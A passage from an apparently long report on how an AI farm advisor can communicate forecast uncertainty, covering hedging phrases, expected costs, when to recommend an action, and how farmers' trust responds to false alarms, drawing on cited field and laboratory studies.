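| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants couldn't tell good moves from bad when they read the original message. Adding hedges where the message was actually mistaken helped them about as much as seeing the board did. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew the right answers, which an advisor in real use doesn't.

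In the more realistic version, the researchers added a hedge when the AI's own estimates of how likely each piece was to be the right one were spread over many pieces. Participants who saw these hedges were much worse at telling right from wrong than those who saw hedges on actual mistakes. They also seemed to do worse than people who saw only the description, but that difference could be due to chance.

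The AI's hedges had little connection with its mistakes. It hedged on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all moves in the study were wrong. Hedging on correct moves also did harm, because participants accepted them 49% of the time, compared with 87% without a hedge. In a larger set of moves, the AI's estimates were somewhat better at identifying mistakes, so more accurate hedges may be possible.

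When the AI described the piece, without hedging, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 percentage points because people could compare the description with their request. An AI advisor can likewise repeat what it has understood: "This is for groundnut on sandy soil, without irrigation, sown tomorrow." A farmer who irrigates from a well will immediately see the mistake.

People may also learn to ignore hedges they hear often. Hedging is more common in Japanese than in English, and Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. Their study covered no Indian languages, so a developer would have to test whether a hedge that makes English speakers cautious has the same effect in Hindi or Telugu.

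### "I'm 90% sure" and "a 90% chance of rain"

"90% sure" from an AI advisor may describe how likely its answer is to be correct. A farmer deciding whether to cut hay needs the chance of rain, which can be very different.

In the earlier hay example, cancelling the contractor on Friday costs $60, rain on the cut hay would cost $200, and the action threshold is 30%. On Friday, the farmer asks the advisor about Saturday's weather.

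If it replies, "There is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday," the farmer should cancel, because going ahead would cost $180 on average.

Now suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain and the advisor replies, "It might rain on Saturday. I'm 90% sure." The 90% is its confidence that "it might rain" is a correct answer. The farmer should go ahead, because the average loss from rain is $40 and canceling costs $60. But a farmer who takes the 90% as the chance of rain will cancel.

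The same confusion can lead a farmer to take too much risk. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% and the advisor replies, "Saturday should be mostly dry. I'm 90% sure." The farmer may conclude that the chance of rain is only 10% and go ahead, which would cost $80 on average, when cancelling would cost $60.

Doubt about the answer still matters, because it can change the chance of rain. Suppose the advisor is 90% sure that it has found the forecast for the right village, and that forecast gives a 20% chance. If it has the wrong village, it knows only the base rate for that time of year, say 50%. The overall chance of rain is:

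0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 50% = 23%

The farmer should still go ahead. If the advisor were only 50% sure of the village, the chance would be 35%, and the farmer should cancel. But the advisor can avoid the problem by asking which village the farmer means.

Choosing between "sure" and "chance" isn't enough to show whether uncertainty comes from a gap in knowledge or from randomness. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) linked phrases like "I'm 90% sure" to gaps in knowledge and phrases like "a 90% chance" to random events. In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) then asked 192 people to rate eight statements that rain tomorrow was 80% likely or certain, on a four-point scale from "most of the current signs point to rain tomorrow" to it usually rains after signs like these. Using "chance" or "probability" instead of "sure" or "certain"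 moved the average rating by only 0.13 points.

Changing "I am" or "I think" to "It is" or "There is" had a much larger effect on a separate scale, making the statements sound about one point more objective. An advisor that says "There is a 90% chance" when it is only guessing therefore makes the guess sound more objective than it is.

People also respond differently to "It is uncertain" and "I am uncertain." *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020) found that people accept "It is uncertain" more readily from someone describing how a decision may turn out, but accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. A first-person hedge may also make people more careful with AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance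 on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

An advisor should give weather forecasts as probabilities, such as "a 20% chance of rain on Saturday in your village". It should say "I'm not sure" only about things it could find out, such as the farmer's village or the dose on a fungicide label, and then ask a question or suggest a way to check.

### Displays that discourage checking

Displaying an AI's uncertainty can make people check its answers less, even though it should encourage them to check the doubtful ones. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty display, while the others saw a bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer, a diagram showing it for each step of the reasoning,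 or red shading on uncertain words.

People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display. They also searched the web less often, for 25% of questions compared with 34%. Shading individual words didn't significantly reduce checking, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the displays made participants' answers more accurate. All four groups were right 62% to 66% of the time, and each accepted roughly half of the AI's wrong answers.

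The diagram may have made people feel they had already examined the answer. But its figures came from a language model's assessment of its own reasoning, so studying them couldn't replace checking other sources. Participants still searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and checking less didn't measurably lower their accuracy. Each level of detail also had a different kind of picture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the detail from the effect of the visual design.

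In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that the most common ways to check an answer were searching online and reading the sources the AI provided. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. A farmer on a voice call can't open a link, but can often check something in the field. An advisor that assumes yesterday's rain reached the farm could add, "Before you sow, dig down to the depth of your hand. If the soil is dry there, tell me, because my advice will change."

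## When to recommend an action as well as give the odds

A farmer who understands that there is a 25% chance of a false onset may still ask whether to sow. India's 2025 programme left that decision to the farmer. An AI advisor can help because it can ask about the farmer's costs and savings, but a recommendation that suits one farm may be wrong for a neighbouring farm.

### The case for giving only the odds

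Aitken and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if a forecast is calibrated, every farmer does at least as well, on average, with the probabilities as with a message that reduces them to a single outcome. They apply David Blackwell's 1953 theorem on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision.

Knowing the probability can't leave a farmer worse off than having only the message, because the farmer can work out which message the probability would have led to and act on that. The farmer can't work out the probability from the message alone.

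Suppose the chance of a false onset is 5% in half of all seasons and 25% in the other half. An advisor that sends the message "The rains have begun" whenever the chance is below 30% will send it every year, and the average risk behind it is 15%. In the earlier wealth table, the household with $200 should sow if the risk is below 18%, so with only this message it sows every year. If it knew each season's probability, it would wait in the 25% seasons. The household with $2,000 should sow if the risk is below 29%, so it would sow every year either way and loses nothing by getting the cruder message.

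The proof assumes that farmers understand the probability and then choose the best action, but students in the frost experiment often failed to do this. It also assumes a forecaster who can't give individual advice, such as a ministry that sends the same text to a whole district. Proposition 1 therefore shows that replacing the odds with a single message can do harm, but it doesn't show that adding a recommendation to the odds can. A farmer who makes full use of the odds could ignore a bad recommendation, but in practice some farmers will follow it.

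### The case for a recommendation

Few people work out a threshold for themselves, as the frost experiment showed. LeClerc reports that on nights when the chance of freezing was just above the 17% threshold, students who saw percentages left the roads unsalted 65% of the time. A recommendation can help. In a second experiment, students who saw only a temperature made this mistake on 52% of such nights, while those who also got a recommendation made it on 43%.

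Farmers also have little time. A farmer with a contractor waiting at the gate may not want to compare 35% with 25%, and an advisor that answers a direct question with only odds may seem evasive.

Low numeracy doesn't seem to be a strong reason to replace the odds with a bare instruction. In the road-salting task, seeing probabilities didn't seriously harm any group's decisions. Grounds found that people with higher numeracy made better decisions whatever kind of forecast they saw. People who struggle with numbers may therefore need help with the decision as well as the forecast, since an instruction alone doesn't seem to make their decisions as good as those of more numerate people.

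### Experiments with odds, advice and both

In the frost experiment, advice alone helped students only a little, although always following it would have given them the lowest possible average cost. On average, they followed the computer aid for only three nights. On the 60 nights with the more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and there was a freeze on 17 of those nights. Good advice produces many such false alarms when the threshold for salting is low, but they look like repeated mistakes to someone who can't see the odds.

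LeClerc then tried explaining the advice. One group saw the calculation behind the 17% threshold, and another read that the advice would pay off in the long run even if it was wrong on some nights. Neither explanation significantly reduced costs, which averaged about $1,075 a night in both groups, compared with $1,082 for advice without an explanation and $1,094 for no advice. Neither group saw each night's chance of freezing, which would have shown how strong the case for salting was.

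People also disregard advice when far more is at stake. When Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents stayed despite mandatory evacuation orders and a warning of "certain death". Some may have had nowhere to go or no way to leave, so this doesn't prove the wording was at fault.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested advice on salting roads, given with and without the probability of freezing. The penalty for an untreated frozen road was $5,000, which made 20% the best threshold for salting. The decision aid recommended salting at different probabilities, so some students got advice based on the wrong threshold. The table shows the average cost per night above the best possible, based on LeClerc's figures for 354 students.

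| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salting | Always following the aid | Students who saw only the advice | Students who saw the advice and the chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $43 | $164 | $108 |
| 20% (the best threshold) | $0 | $130 | $71 |
| 30% | $43 | $113 | $74 |
| 40% | $218 | $122 | $77 |

Students who saw only a temperature, with no advice or probability, averaged $164. Adding the probability reduced costs at every threshold and made students more likely to follow the aid when its threshold was right.

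The last row matters most for an AI advisor, because an advisor will often misjudge a farmer's threshold. Always following the aid that recommended acting only when the chance reached 40% would have cost $218 a night more than necessary. Students who could also see the odds lost only $77, almost the same as those who had the best advice. They seem to have ignored the aid when its advice looked wrong for the odds they saw.

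It is less clear whether a recommendation improves on odds alone. LeClerc concludes that combining the two works best, but the experiment behind this conclusion had no group that saw only the odds. Students who saw both did $67 to $87 a night better than those who saw only a temperature. In the earlier experiment, students with odds alone did about $50 better on the nights with the more accurate forecasts. The two experiments had different students and covered different numbers of nights, so the recommendation may not explain the gap. A conference abstract on closely related work, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that adding recommendations to probabilities brought no further improvement.

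There is therefore much stronger evidence for adding odds to a recommendation than for the reverse. An advisor that makes a recommendation should always give the probability too. Recommendations may help farmers more than they helped the students, who had dozens of nights to develop their own rule, but nobody has shown this for a decision made once a season.

### Why farmers left many decision aids unused

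Agricultural scientists built computer tools that gave farmers recommendations long before language models existed. In Australia, a system called SIRATAC advised cotton growers on when to spray against insects. In the United States, GOSSYM-COMAX combined a simulation of the cotton plant with rules for irrigation and fertiliser. Both had loyal users, but neither came into lasting use among most growers.

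In a 2002 review of farm decision tools, the Australian scientist Robert McCown argued that many developers had tried to replace the farmer's way of deciding with their own. Farmers' own methods already worked reasonably well and accounted for things the software left out, such as a broken sprayer or a son's wedding. Some growers also stopped using a tool once they had learned its rules, which would look like a failure if success were measured by the number of users, even though the tool had taught them something.

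Yield Prophet, by contrast, shows farmers the range of possible yields without recommending an action. The Birchip Cropping Group, a farmers' organisation in Victoria, Australia, launched the online service in the early 2000s with scientists from CSIRO, the national research agency. The service simulates a particular field using soil tests and the rain that has fallen so far, then completes the season with the weather from each past year on record. With 100 years of records, the farmer sees 100 possible yields and can check how they change with, for example, extra nitrogen. Its developers learned that farmers used it to test their own expectations, often together with an adviser, and came to see its purpose as improving farmers' judgment instead of replacing it.

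Farmers are still reluctant to use decision aids. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat with fungicide. Each farmer saw three pairs of offers, with one offer in each pair from a human advisor and the other from an AI tool. Each offer gave the share of past recommendations that had improved results (85%, 90% or 95%), and the farmers stated how much they would pay for it. Those who were more anxious about AI would pay less for the tool's advice, relative to the human's, even when its record was just as good. The offers were hypothetical, and the survey didn't test whether explaining the odds would reduce the aversion.

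Farmers' concerns about AI tools go beyond distrust of the recommendations. *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Joosse, 2024) describes a survey of 312 maize and soybean farmers in South Dakota. Of these, 70% worried mostly about cost, data security and the knowledge needed to use the tools, and somewhat less about whether the recommendations were sound. Another 22% were highly concerned about all four. A free advisor on WhatsApp avoids some of these problems, but better wording won't reassure a farmer who is worried about data security.

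Crop advisors, whom many American farmers consult, have similar concerns. In a 2026 choice experiment described by the University of Vermont, Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues asked more than 2,000 crop advisors to compare AI tools that differed in features such as cost, accuracy and data ownership. The advisors preferred tools that needed little data entry to more accurate ones that needed a lot. They also wanted to be able to adjust a tool to local conditions, edit its recommendations and check them in the field. Crop advisors have an interest in tools that don't replace them, and a smallholder with no professional to consult may want more direct advice. But both can use a recommendation that comes with its reasons, because they can correct it if a reason is wrong.

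Farmers' preference for entering little data also limits how much an AI advisor can ask. Four questions about costs and savings may be reasonable before sowing but too many before every spray.

### What a spray warning means

Many tools for crop disease only give a warning when conditions favour an outbreak, without odds or a full recommendation. Massfeller and colleagues cite research which found that tools for timing fungicide could halve its use, compared with spraying by the calendar, without increasing the risk of disease. But whether a farmer should spray after a warning depends on how common the disease is locally.

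Suppose a tool gives a warning before 85% of outbreaks and a false alarm in 30% of safe periods. The table shows what happens over 2,000 periods in two districts.

| | Outbreaks in 15% of periods | Outbreaks in 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 300 | 100 |
| Outbreaks with a warning | 255 | 85 |
| Safe periods | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| Safe periods with a warning | 510 | 570 |
| Chance of an outbreak after a warning | 255 / 765 = 33% | 85 / 655 = 13% |
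| Chance of an outbreak without a warning | 45 / 1,235 = 4% | 15 / 1,345 = 1% |

The general formula, with b as the base rate, is:

chance of an outbreak after a warning = (0.85 × b) / (0.85 × b + 0.30 × (1 − b))

In the earlier example, a $30 spray prevented a loss of $150, which gave a threshold of 20%. At that threshold, the farmer should spray after a warning in the first district, where a warning means a 33% chance of an outbreak, but not in the second, where it means 13%. The tool is equally good at detecting outbreaks in both districts, but outbreaks are rarer in the second, so a larger share of the warnings there are false alarms.

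Compared with never spraying, spraying after every warning saves the farmer $765 per 100 periods in the first district but costs $345 more in the second. Spraying after a warning saves money only where outbreaks occur in more than about 8% of periods.

An advisor that turns such a warning into "Spray now" is assuming both a base rate and a threshold. It should instead combine the warning with the local base rate and give the result: "The disease tool has issued a warning. In your district, about 13 in 100 warnings like this are followed by an outbreak." For a farmer with the costs above, it can add, "At your costs, I wouldn't spray yet." A grower with a more valuable crop and a threshold of 10% should spray after the same warning.

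The base rate has to match the farm as well. A field that had the disease last year, or is sown with a susceptible variety, may have a base rate of 15% even if the district average is 5%. Asking which variety the farmer sowed could therefore change the recommendation.

### Expressing uncertainty as an expected cost

An advisor can also express uncertainty as the average cost of being wrong for each choice, which a confidence score leaves out. Suppose an unnecessary spray costs $30 and untreated disease costs $150. If there is an 80% chance of disease and the farmer sprays, the 20% chance that the spray was unnecessary costs $6 on average (0.20 × $30). If there is an 80% chance of no disease and the farmer doesn't spray, the 20% chance of disease costs $30 on average (0.20 × $150). The advisor is 80% confident in both cases, but the average cost of being wrong is five times as high in the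 second.

Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, tried this approach on an AI model that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor. Bench converted the model's confidence in each result into an expected cost in dollars, using assumed costs for unnecessary tests and for strokes that follow a missed case. The results with the highest expected cost could then be set aside for a repeat measurement. Setting aside these results instead of the least confident ones reduced the average cost of acting on the rest by 3.5%, 8.1% or 13.2%, depending on the assumed stroke risk. The benefit was largest when a missed case cost far more than a false alarm. When Bench added noise to the sensor data, the benefit disappeared in the version with the smallest difference between the two costs.

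Bench warns that a cost figure can seem more objective than it is if people don't see the assumptions behind it. The same forecast implies different costs on different farms, so an advisor should state the prices it used. Bench didn't test whether users understand expected costs, which can mislead because they are averages. If rain would cost a farmer $160 and the chance is 35%, the expected cost is $56, but the farmer will lose either nothing or $160. A household that can't afford to lose $160 needs to know that, so an advisor should give the probability and the possible loss along with the expected cost.

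### A recommendation for harvest

Suppose a farmer has ripe grain that is still slightly damp. Harvesting today means paying $40 a hectare to dry it. Leaving it to dry in the field avoids that cost, but heavy rain would do $160 of damage per hectare. The cost-loss rule favors harvesting today if the chance of heavy rain is above 40 / 160, or 25%. The forecast gives a 35% chance of heavy rain before the grain would be dry, so waiting would cost $56 a hectare on average, compared with $40 for harvesting now.

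The advisor could write:

"I recommend harvesting today. There is a 35% chance of at least 20 mm of rain in your area by Saturday night. About 35 in 100 weeks with a forecast like this bring that much rain. You told me drying costs $40 a hectare and rain would do $160 of damage. At those costs, harvesting now pays if the chance of rain is above 25%. If drying would cost you more than $56, or the chance falls below 25% before you start, waiting is better."

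The recommendation comes first because the farmer asked for one, and including the costs lets the farmer spot a mistake. For example, the recommendation would change if the price of drying has risen to $60. It would also change if rain would do less than about $114 of damage, perhaps because the grain is going to be animal feed and some discolouration doesn't matter.

The recommendation also depends on the farmer having to decide today. If the rain isn't due until Saturday and a harvester will be free on Thursday, it may be worth waiting for tomorrow's forecast, as long as the dryer will still have room.

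Farmers often prefer to do part of the job. The table shows what this would mean here.

| Harvested today | Cost if it stays dry | Cost if it rains | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hectares | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Five hectares | $200 | $1,000 | $480 |
| None | $0 | $1,600 | $560 |

If all the fields are alike, harvesting half costs $80 more on average than harvesting everything. It still makes sense if the farmer can't pay $400 for drying this week or the harvester can cover only five hectares before the rain.

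Fields usually differ, so harvesting some of them first can be the best choice. Drying grain from the ripest field might cost only $25 per hectare, which gives a threshold of 16%, while drying grain from the greenest might cost $70, for a threshold of 44%. At a 35% chance of rain, the farmer should harvest the ripest field today and leave the greenest. To recommend this, the advisor only has to ask which fields are driest.

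If the farmer doesn't want to discuss money, the advisor can make the recommendation conditional: "Harvest today if rain would cost you more than three times what drying costs." At a 35% chance of rain, the threshold is about 2.9 times, rounded here to three. Most farmers can make this comparison without giving the advisor any prices.

As with sowing, rough figures for costs and damage are enough if the probability is clearly above or below the farmer's threshold. The advisor should recommend an action outright only in that case. Before release, developers also need to test that the recommendation stays the same when a farmer words the question differently.

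Some farmers will insist on a yes or no about whether to harvest today. Refusing to answer would leave them to guess, and a bare "yes" would hide that it probably won't rain. The advisor can say, "Yes, I would harvest today. It will probably stay dry, but a 35% chance of rain is too high when rain costs four times as much as drying." If the chance were 26%, waiting would cost about $42 a hectare on average, compared with $40 for harvesting. The advisor could then say, "Yes, but it's close enough that waiting is reasonable if you have a good reason to."

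## How past seasons and missed forecasts affect trust

When a farmer harvests early because of a 35% chance of rain, it stays dry about two times in three. The advice was sound, but the farmer has paid to dry the crop and may think the advice was wrong, which can affect whether they listen next time. People judge stated odds against what they have seen, so seasons from long before the farmer first asked an advisor affect trust too.

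### Odds read and odds lived through

*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) describes experiments in which students chose between two decks of cards. In one example, every card in the first deck paid $1, while 10% of the cards in the second paid $10 and the rest paid nothing. Students who read the odds before choosing tended to give rare outcomes too much weight. Those who didn't know the odds but could turn over as many cards as they liked tended to give rare outcomes too little weight, because most of them hadn't drawn one recently. If they had just drawn one, they gave it too much weight.

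Farmers also learn about the start of the rains from experience, but they get only one observation a year. If a false onset comes in one season in ten, there is a 59% chance that a farmer has seen none in the past five seasons. A farmer who has seen at least one has experienced a rate of 20% or more. No five seasons can match the true rate, so an advisor's "10%" will sound too high to some farmers and too low to others. LeClerc suggests that repeated false alarms may make people who have lived through a risk think it even less likely.

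Experience can also help people use probabilities. Hansen and colleagues cite research on doctors, who often neglect the frequency of a disease when they read it as a statistic but use it well when they have learned it from their own patients. Hansen's team therefore built a tutorial for Florida growers that started from winters they could remember. It showed the rainfall of each past winter, sorted the winters from driest to wettest, and counted how many had exceeded a given amount. It then turned the counts into probabilities and showed how they shift in La Niña years, when the equatorial Pacific is cooler than usual.

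Most of the thirteen people who tried the tutorial answered its questions correctly, and afterwards more of them were willing to change their plans in response to a forecast. The study had no comparison group, and the local farm advisory service had picked people it thought would be interested. Still, an AI advisor could easily copy the idea by telling a farmer that a long dry spell followed 5 of the last 20 similar starts to the season, and naming the years.

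### What farmers remember

Farmers' memories of past seasons are less reliable than rainfall or temperature records. The Florida growers recalled 13 years with freezes since about 1970, while official data showed 7. Some of the extra freezes may have been real, because a field can be several degrees colder than the nearest weather station. But the growers' memories also depended on what had threatened their crops. None mentioned drought or extreme heat, which they could manage with irrigation. About two-thirds saw a pattern in the weather, such as a hard freeze or hurricane every eight to ten years. If freezes don't follow a cycle, a grower who expects them to will take too little care in the winters after a freeze.

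In Argentina, Hansen and colleagues found signs of wishful thinking. Farmers who wanted more rain in December remembered wetter Decembers than farmers who wanted less. In a separate exercise, 14 farmers planned a season on an imaginary farm, first without a forecast and then with one for a dry La Niña spring. With the forecast, their average worry about the climate rose from 7.5 to 8.4 out of 10, while their worry about politics fell from 8.6 to 8.1, although the political situation hadn't changed. Most kept to their usual crop rotation with and without the forecast.

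These farmers also cared about avoiding regret. They gave that goal an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 3.8 among their technical advisers, although only three advisers took part. A farmer who loses a crop after following a forecast may feel worse than one who loses it by doing what the family has always done.

An advisor should take the base rate from weather station records and use the farmer's memory to find out how conditions on the farm differ from those at the station. If the farmer remembers twice as many freezes as the station recorded, the advisor could ask whether cold air settles in that field.

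### Coffee farmers after a false alarm

The most detailed evidence on how farmers respond to missed forecasts comes from Karnataka, in southern India. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) first had 1,212 coffee farmers play games for small payments. In one round, the farmers advised a tea seller who did better in the rain. They saw the chance of rain in two villages, chose one for the seller, and staked between one and five points on their choice. The game then drew the weather at random using the stated probability, so every forecast was perfectly calibrated.

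Misses still discouraged the farmers. They chose the better village 87.5% of the time and staked 4.2 points on average after a forecast that had come true, but chose it about 3 percentage points less often and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less after one that hadn't. Precision Development's account of the games, *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making*, adds that farmers were less likely to expect rain after a false alarm.

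The researchers then worked with the Coffee Board of India on a real forecast service for more than 27,000 farmers. Every five days, a voice call gave the rainfall expected over the next five days in an area about 18 km across. In randomly chosen villages, the call also gave the chance of rain. The researchers counted a forecast as a false alarm if it put the chance of rain above 50% and no rain fell.

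After a false alarm, farmers were 9.2 percentage points less likely to answer the next call, a fall of about 15% from the usual rate of 60.6%. When the researchers compared each farmer only with the same farmer at other times, the fall was 4.5 points, or about 7%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the roughly 340,000 calls covered only 21 forecast areas, and farmers in the same area shared the same false alarms.

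A farmer can ignore a call and still trust the service, so the researchers also surveyed about 500 of its users. When the last forecast had been correct, 54% said they had relied on the service for a decision in the past month. After a false alarm, that share was 14.5 percentage points lower. The share who said they trusted the forecasts was only 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

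Farmers with more at stake reacted more strongly. The fall in answering was 5.3 points larger among growers of arabica, the more weather-sensitive kind of coffee, and 1.6 points larger among farmers without working irrigation, so a service may lose the farmers who need it most. Farmers in places with very variable rainfall were more forgiving, and their answering fell by 6.2 points, compared with 11.1 elsewhere. *Perceived links between climate change and weather forecast accuracy* (Guido, Lopus and colleagues, 2021) raises a different possibility, that smallholders who see the climate changing may come to think forecasts are less accurate.

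Giving the chance of rain didn't prevent discouragement. Answering fell by 9.8 points among farmers who heard probabilities and by 8.3 points among those who heard only an amount, a difference small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that people turn a high probability into a prediction and then count it as right or wrong. Surendra and colleagues describe trust in this way:

new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × result

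The result is 1 if the forecast event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w shrinks as the farmer gains experience, from 0.2 for the first forecast to 0.02 for the tenth in the paper's example. A miss on the first forecast lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.40, while a miss on the tenth would lower it only from 0.50 to 0.49. The formula treats a 55% forecast and a 95% forecast alike. Trust in a perfectly calibrated advisor whose forecasts were all 60% would drift towards 0.60.

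### A good start and extra explanations

The formula implies that early forecasts matter most, and the service's data support this. In this part of the analysis, a false alarm normally reduced answering by 12.9 points. The reduction was 4.6 points (about 36%) smaller among farmers whose first five forecasts had all been correct.

No forecaster can guarantee such a start. If an advisor says 80% each time and is well calibrated, the chance of five correct forecasts in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it says 95% each time, the chance is 77%. A developer could improve the odds by launching a service in a season when short-range forecasts are most reliable. But farmers might then trust a forecast of the rains three weeks ahead just as much, so the advisor would have to tell them how much less reliable the longer forecast is.

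Surendra and colleagues also tested whether explaining probability would help. Every two weeks, some farmers received an extra call explaining that an 80% chance of rain means rain 8 times out of 10, and that forecasts are sometimes wrong. The extra calls slightly reduced the effect of incorrect forecasts, but they lowered the share of forecast calls that farmers answered by about 3 percentage points overall. Farmers also answered fewer of the service's ordinary calls about growing coffee, probably because they were tired of getting so many calls.

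The extra calls softened the effect of incorrect forecasts, but not enough to make up for the drop in answering that the calls caused. The researchers estimate that the calls would lower answering by 7.7 points for a farmer who received no incorrect forecasts, and that the softening would offset 7.4 of those points if every forecast was incorrect. The calls would therefore never have increased answering, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small gain for farmers who received many incorrect forecasts. An AI advisor can avoid extra calls by putting the explanation in the answer itself, as in "25 out of 100 seasons like this", but nobody has tested whether that would soften the effect of an incorrect forecast.

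### False alarms in the laboratory

The road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn shows the effect of false alarms more clearly, because the researchers controlled how often they happened. One decision aid recommended salting at a 10% chance of freezing and another at 30%. Always following either aid would have worked equally well, but the 10% aid gave many more false alarms. Students who saw only the advice did $51 a night worse with the 10% aid than with the 30% aid. When students could also see the chance of freezing, the gap was $34.

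*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports that the researchers considered the effect of false alarms significant but moderate. In the study, slightly reducing false alarms didn't make students noticeably more likely to follow the advice. An advisor therefore has little to gain by withholding sound warnings to look more accurate. In the earlier harvest example, a farmer who ignored a 35% chance of rain would lose an extra $16 a hectare on average.

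The students followed advice more often when it came with a probability, but probabilities made no visible difference to how coffee farmers reacted to a missed forecast. These findings are compatible because the students went through dozens of nights in one sitting and could learn that the event usually doesn't happen after a 20% warning, while the coffee farmers got only one forecast every five days.

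### Seasonal forecasts in Zimbabwe and Ceará

In 1997, as a strong El Niño developed, forecasters warned that southern Africa was more likely than usual to have a dry season. They gave probabilities, but in Zimbabwe the public message became a prediction of drought. Banks cut lending to farmers, and many farmers planted less. Much of the country then had close to normal rainfall, and some farmers lost income because they had planted less. The original forecast had allowed for normal rainfall, but many farmers concluded that the forecasters had been wrong.

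In a 2002 study of forecast use in Zimbabwe, Patt and Gwata suggested that a probability forecast would keep its credibility better than a deterministic one. The coffee study casts doubt on this when farmers only hear a recorded number. Conversation and practice may help more. Hansen and colleagues describe betting games that Patt played with Zimbabwean farmers, using a spinner with known odds. At first the farmers spread their bets across the outcomes, but by the fifth game many consistently bet on the one with the highest expected payoff. In 2005, Patt, Suarez and Gwata reported that farmers who discussed the seasonal forecast in a short workshop were more likely to use it than farmers who heard it in other ways.

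Patt also found that farmers in Zimbabwe's communal areas called most years "dry" and very few "normal". These farmers could judge a forecast of "normal rain" wrong in a year when rain gauge measurements show it was right. Forecasters and farmers can agree on what happened only if the forecast included a specific amount of rain and a period.

An early success may not protect a forecaster for long. In Ceará, a drought-prone state in northeastern Brazil, the state weather agency, FUNCEME, won praise for its forecast of the 1992 drought, and the state government used its advice to decide when to hand out seed. Later forecasts that didn't match the rain on farmers' own land damaged its reputation. Lemos and colleagues described in 2002 how politicians had oversold the forecasts and how many poor farmers lacked the means to act on them. Tying seed distribution to the forecasts made matters worse,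 because farmers who disagreed with a forecast still had to wait for the seed.

### What five seasons can show

Suppose seasons are independent and an advisor tells a farmer every year that the rains have an 80% chance of continuing after sowing. If the advisor is well calibrated, the chance of at least one miss in five seasons is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The table compares this advisor with an overconfident one that also forecasts 80% but is right only 60% of the time.

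| Misses in five seasons | Calibrated advisor | Overconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 8% |
| One | 41% | 26% |
| Two | 20% | 35% |
| Three or more | 6% | 32% |

A calibrated advisor and an overconfident one each have about a 60% chance of one or two misses. A farmer who keeps any advisor with at most one miss has a 26% chance of dropping the calibrated one and a 34% chance of keeping the overconfident one. Getting both risks down to 5% would take about fifty seasons. A real advisor is even harder to judge, because its stated confidence may be 80% one year and 55% the next. Asking neighbours adds little, since they had the same weather.

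Some loss of trust after a miss is still reasonable. If a farmer first thinks the two advisors are equally likely, one miss lowers the chance of having the calibrated one from 50% to 33%, while one success raises it only to 57%. But a single miss, such as the 2026 forecast for Kerala, is weak evidence. The developer has to supply better evidence from many seasons and regions. An advisor could say, "A dry spell followed 11 of the 40 forecasts like this one that gave it about a 25% chance."

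### Recording the odds and announcing changes

An advisor should record the odds it gives, because people misremember what they expected. In a 1975 study, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A farmer who lost seedlings may likewise remember that the risk was obvious, or that the advisor had promised rain.

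The record should include the event, place, dates and probability, the time of the forecast, the costs the farmer gave, and any recommendation. The advisor should store these as fixed values and look them up later, because a language model that reconstructs them from a long conversation could get them wrong.

If the odds change while the farmer can still act, the advisor should give the new figure, the old one and the reason for the change, so the farmer knows whether the weather has changed or the advisor has corrected a mistake, such as using the wrong village. Since extra calls put the coffee farmers off, the advisor should start a new conversation only when the change could alter the decision. For the harvest with a 25% threshold, the advisor can wait until the farmer next asks before reporting a fall from 35% to 30%, but should report a fall to 20% without waiting because it is below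 the threshold.

People also tend to judge a revised risk by its direction. Hohle and Teigen found in 2015 that people who learn that a forecaster has raised a probability expect it to rise again. A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, so its next change should be unpredictable. Suppose the chance of a false onset is 25% today, and next week's forecast will put it at either 40% or 15%. The first must then have a 40% chance and the second a 60% chance:

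0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 15% = 25%

This holds whether the forecast rose to today's 25% from 15% last week or fell from 35%. If rises in past forecasts were usually followed by further rises, the developer should correct the forecasts.

The direction of change can lead to mistakes either way. The household with $2,000 in the sowing example has a threshold of 29%. If its risk rises from 15% to 25%, it may hold off although sowing is still the better choice. If the risk falls from 40% to 32%, it may sow too soon. The advisor should therefore compare the new figure with the threshold:

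"The chance of a long dry spell has risen from 15% last Wednesday to 25% now because the new forecast shows weaker rain at the end of the month. From what you told me about your costs and savings, I would still sow if the chance is below 29%. It could be higher or lower next Wednesday."

### Reviewing what happened

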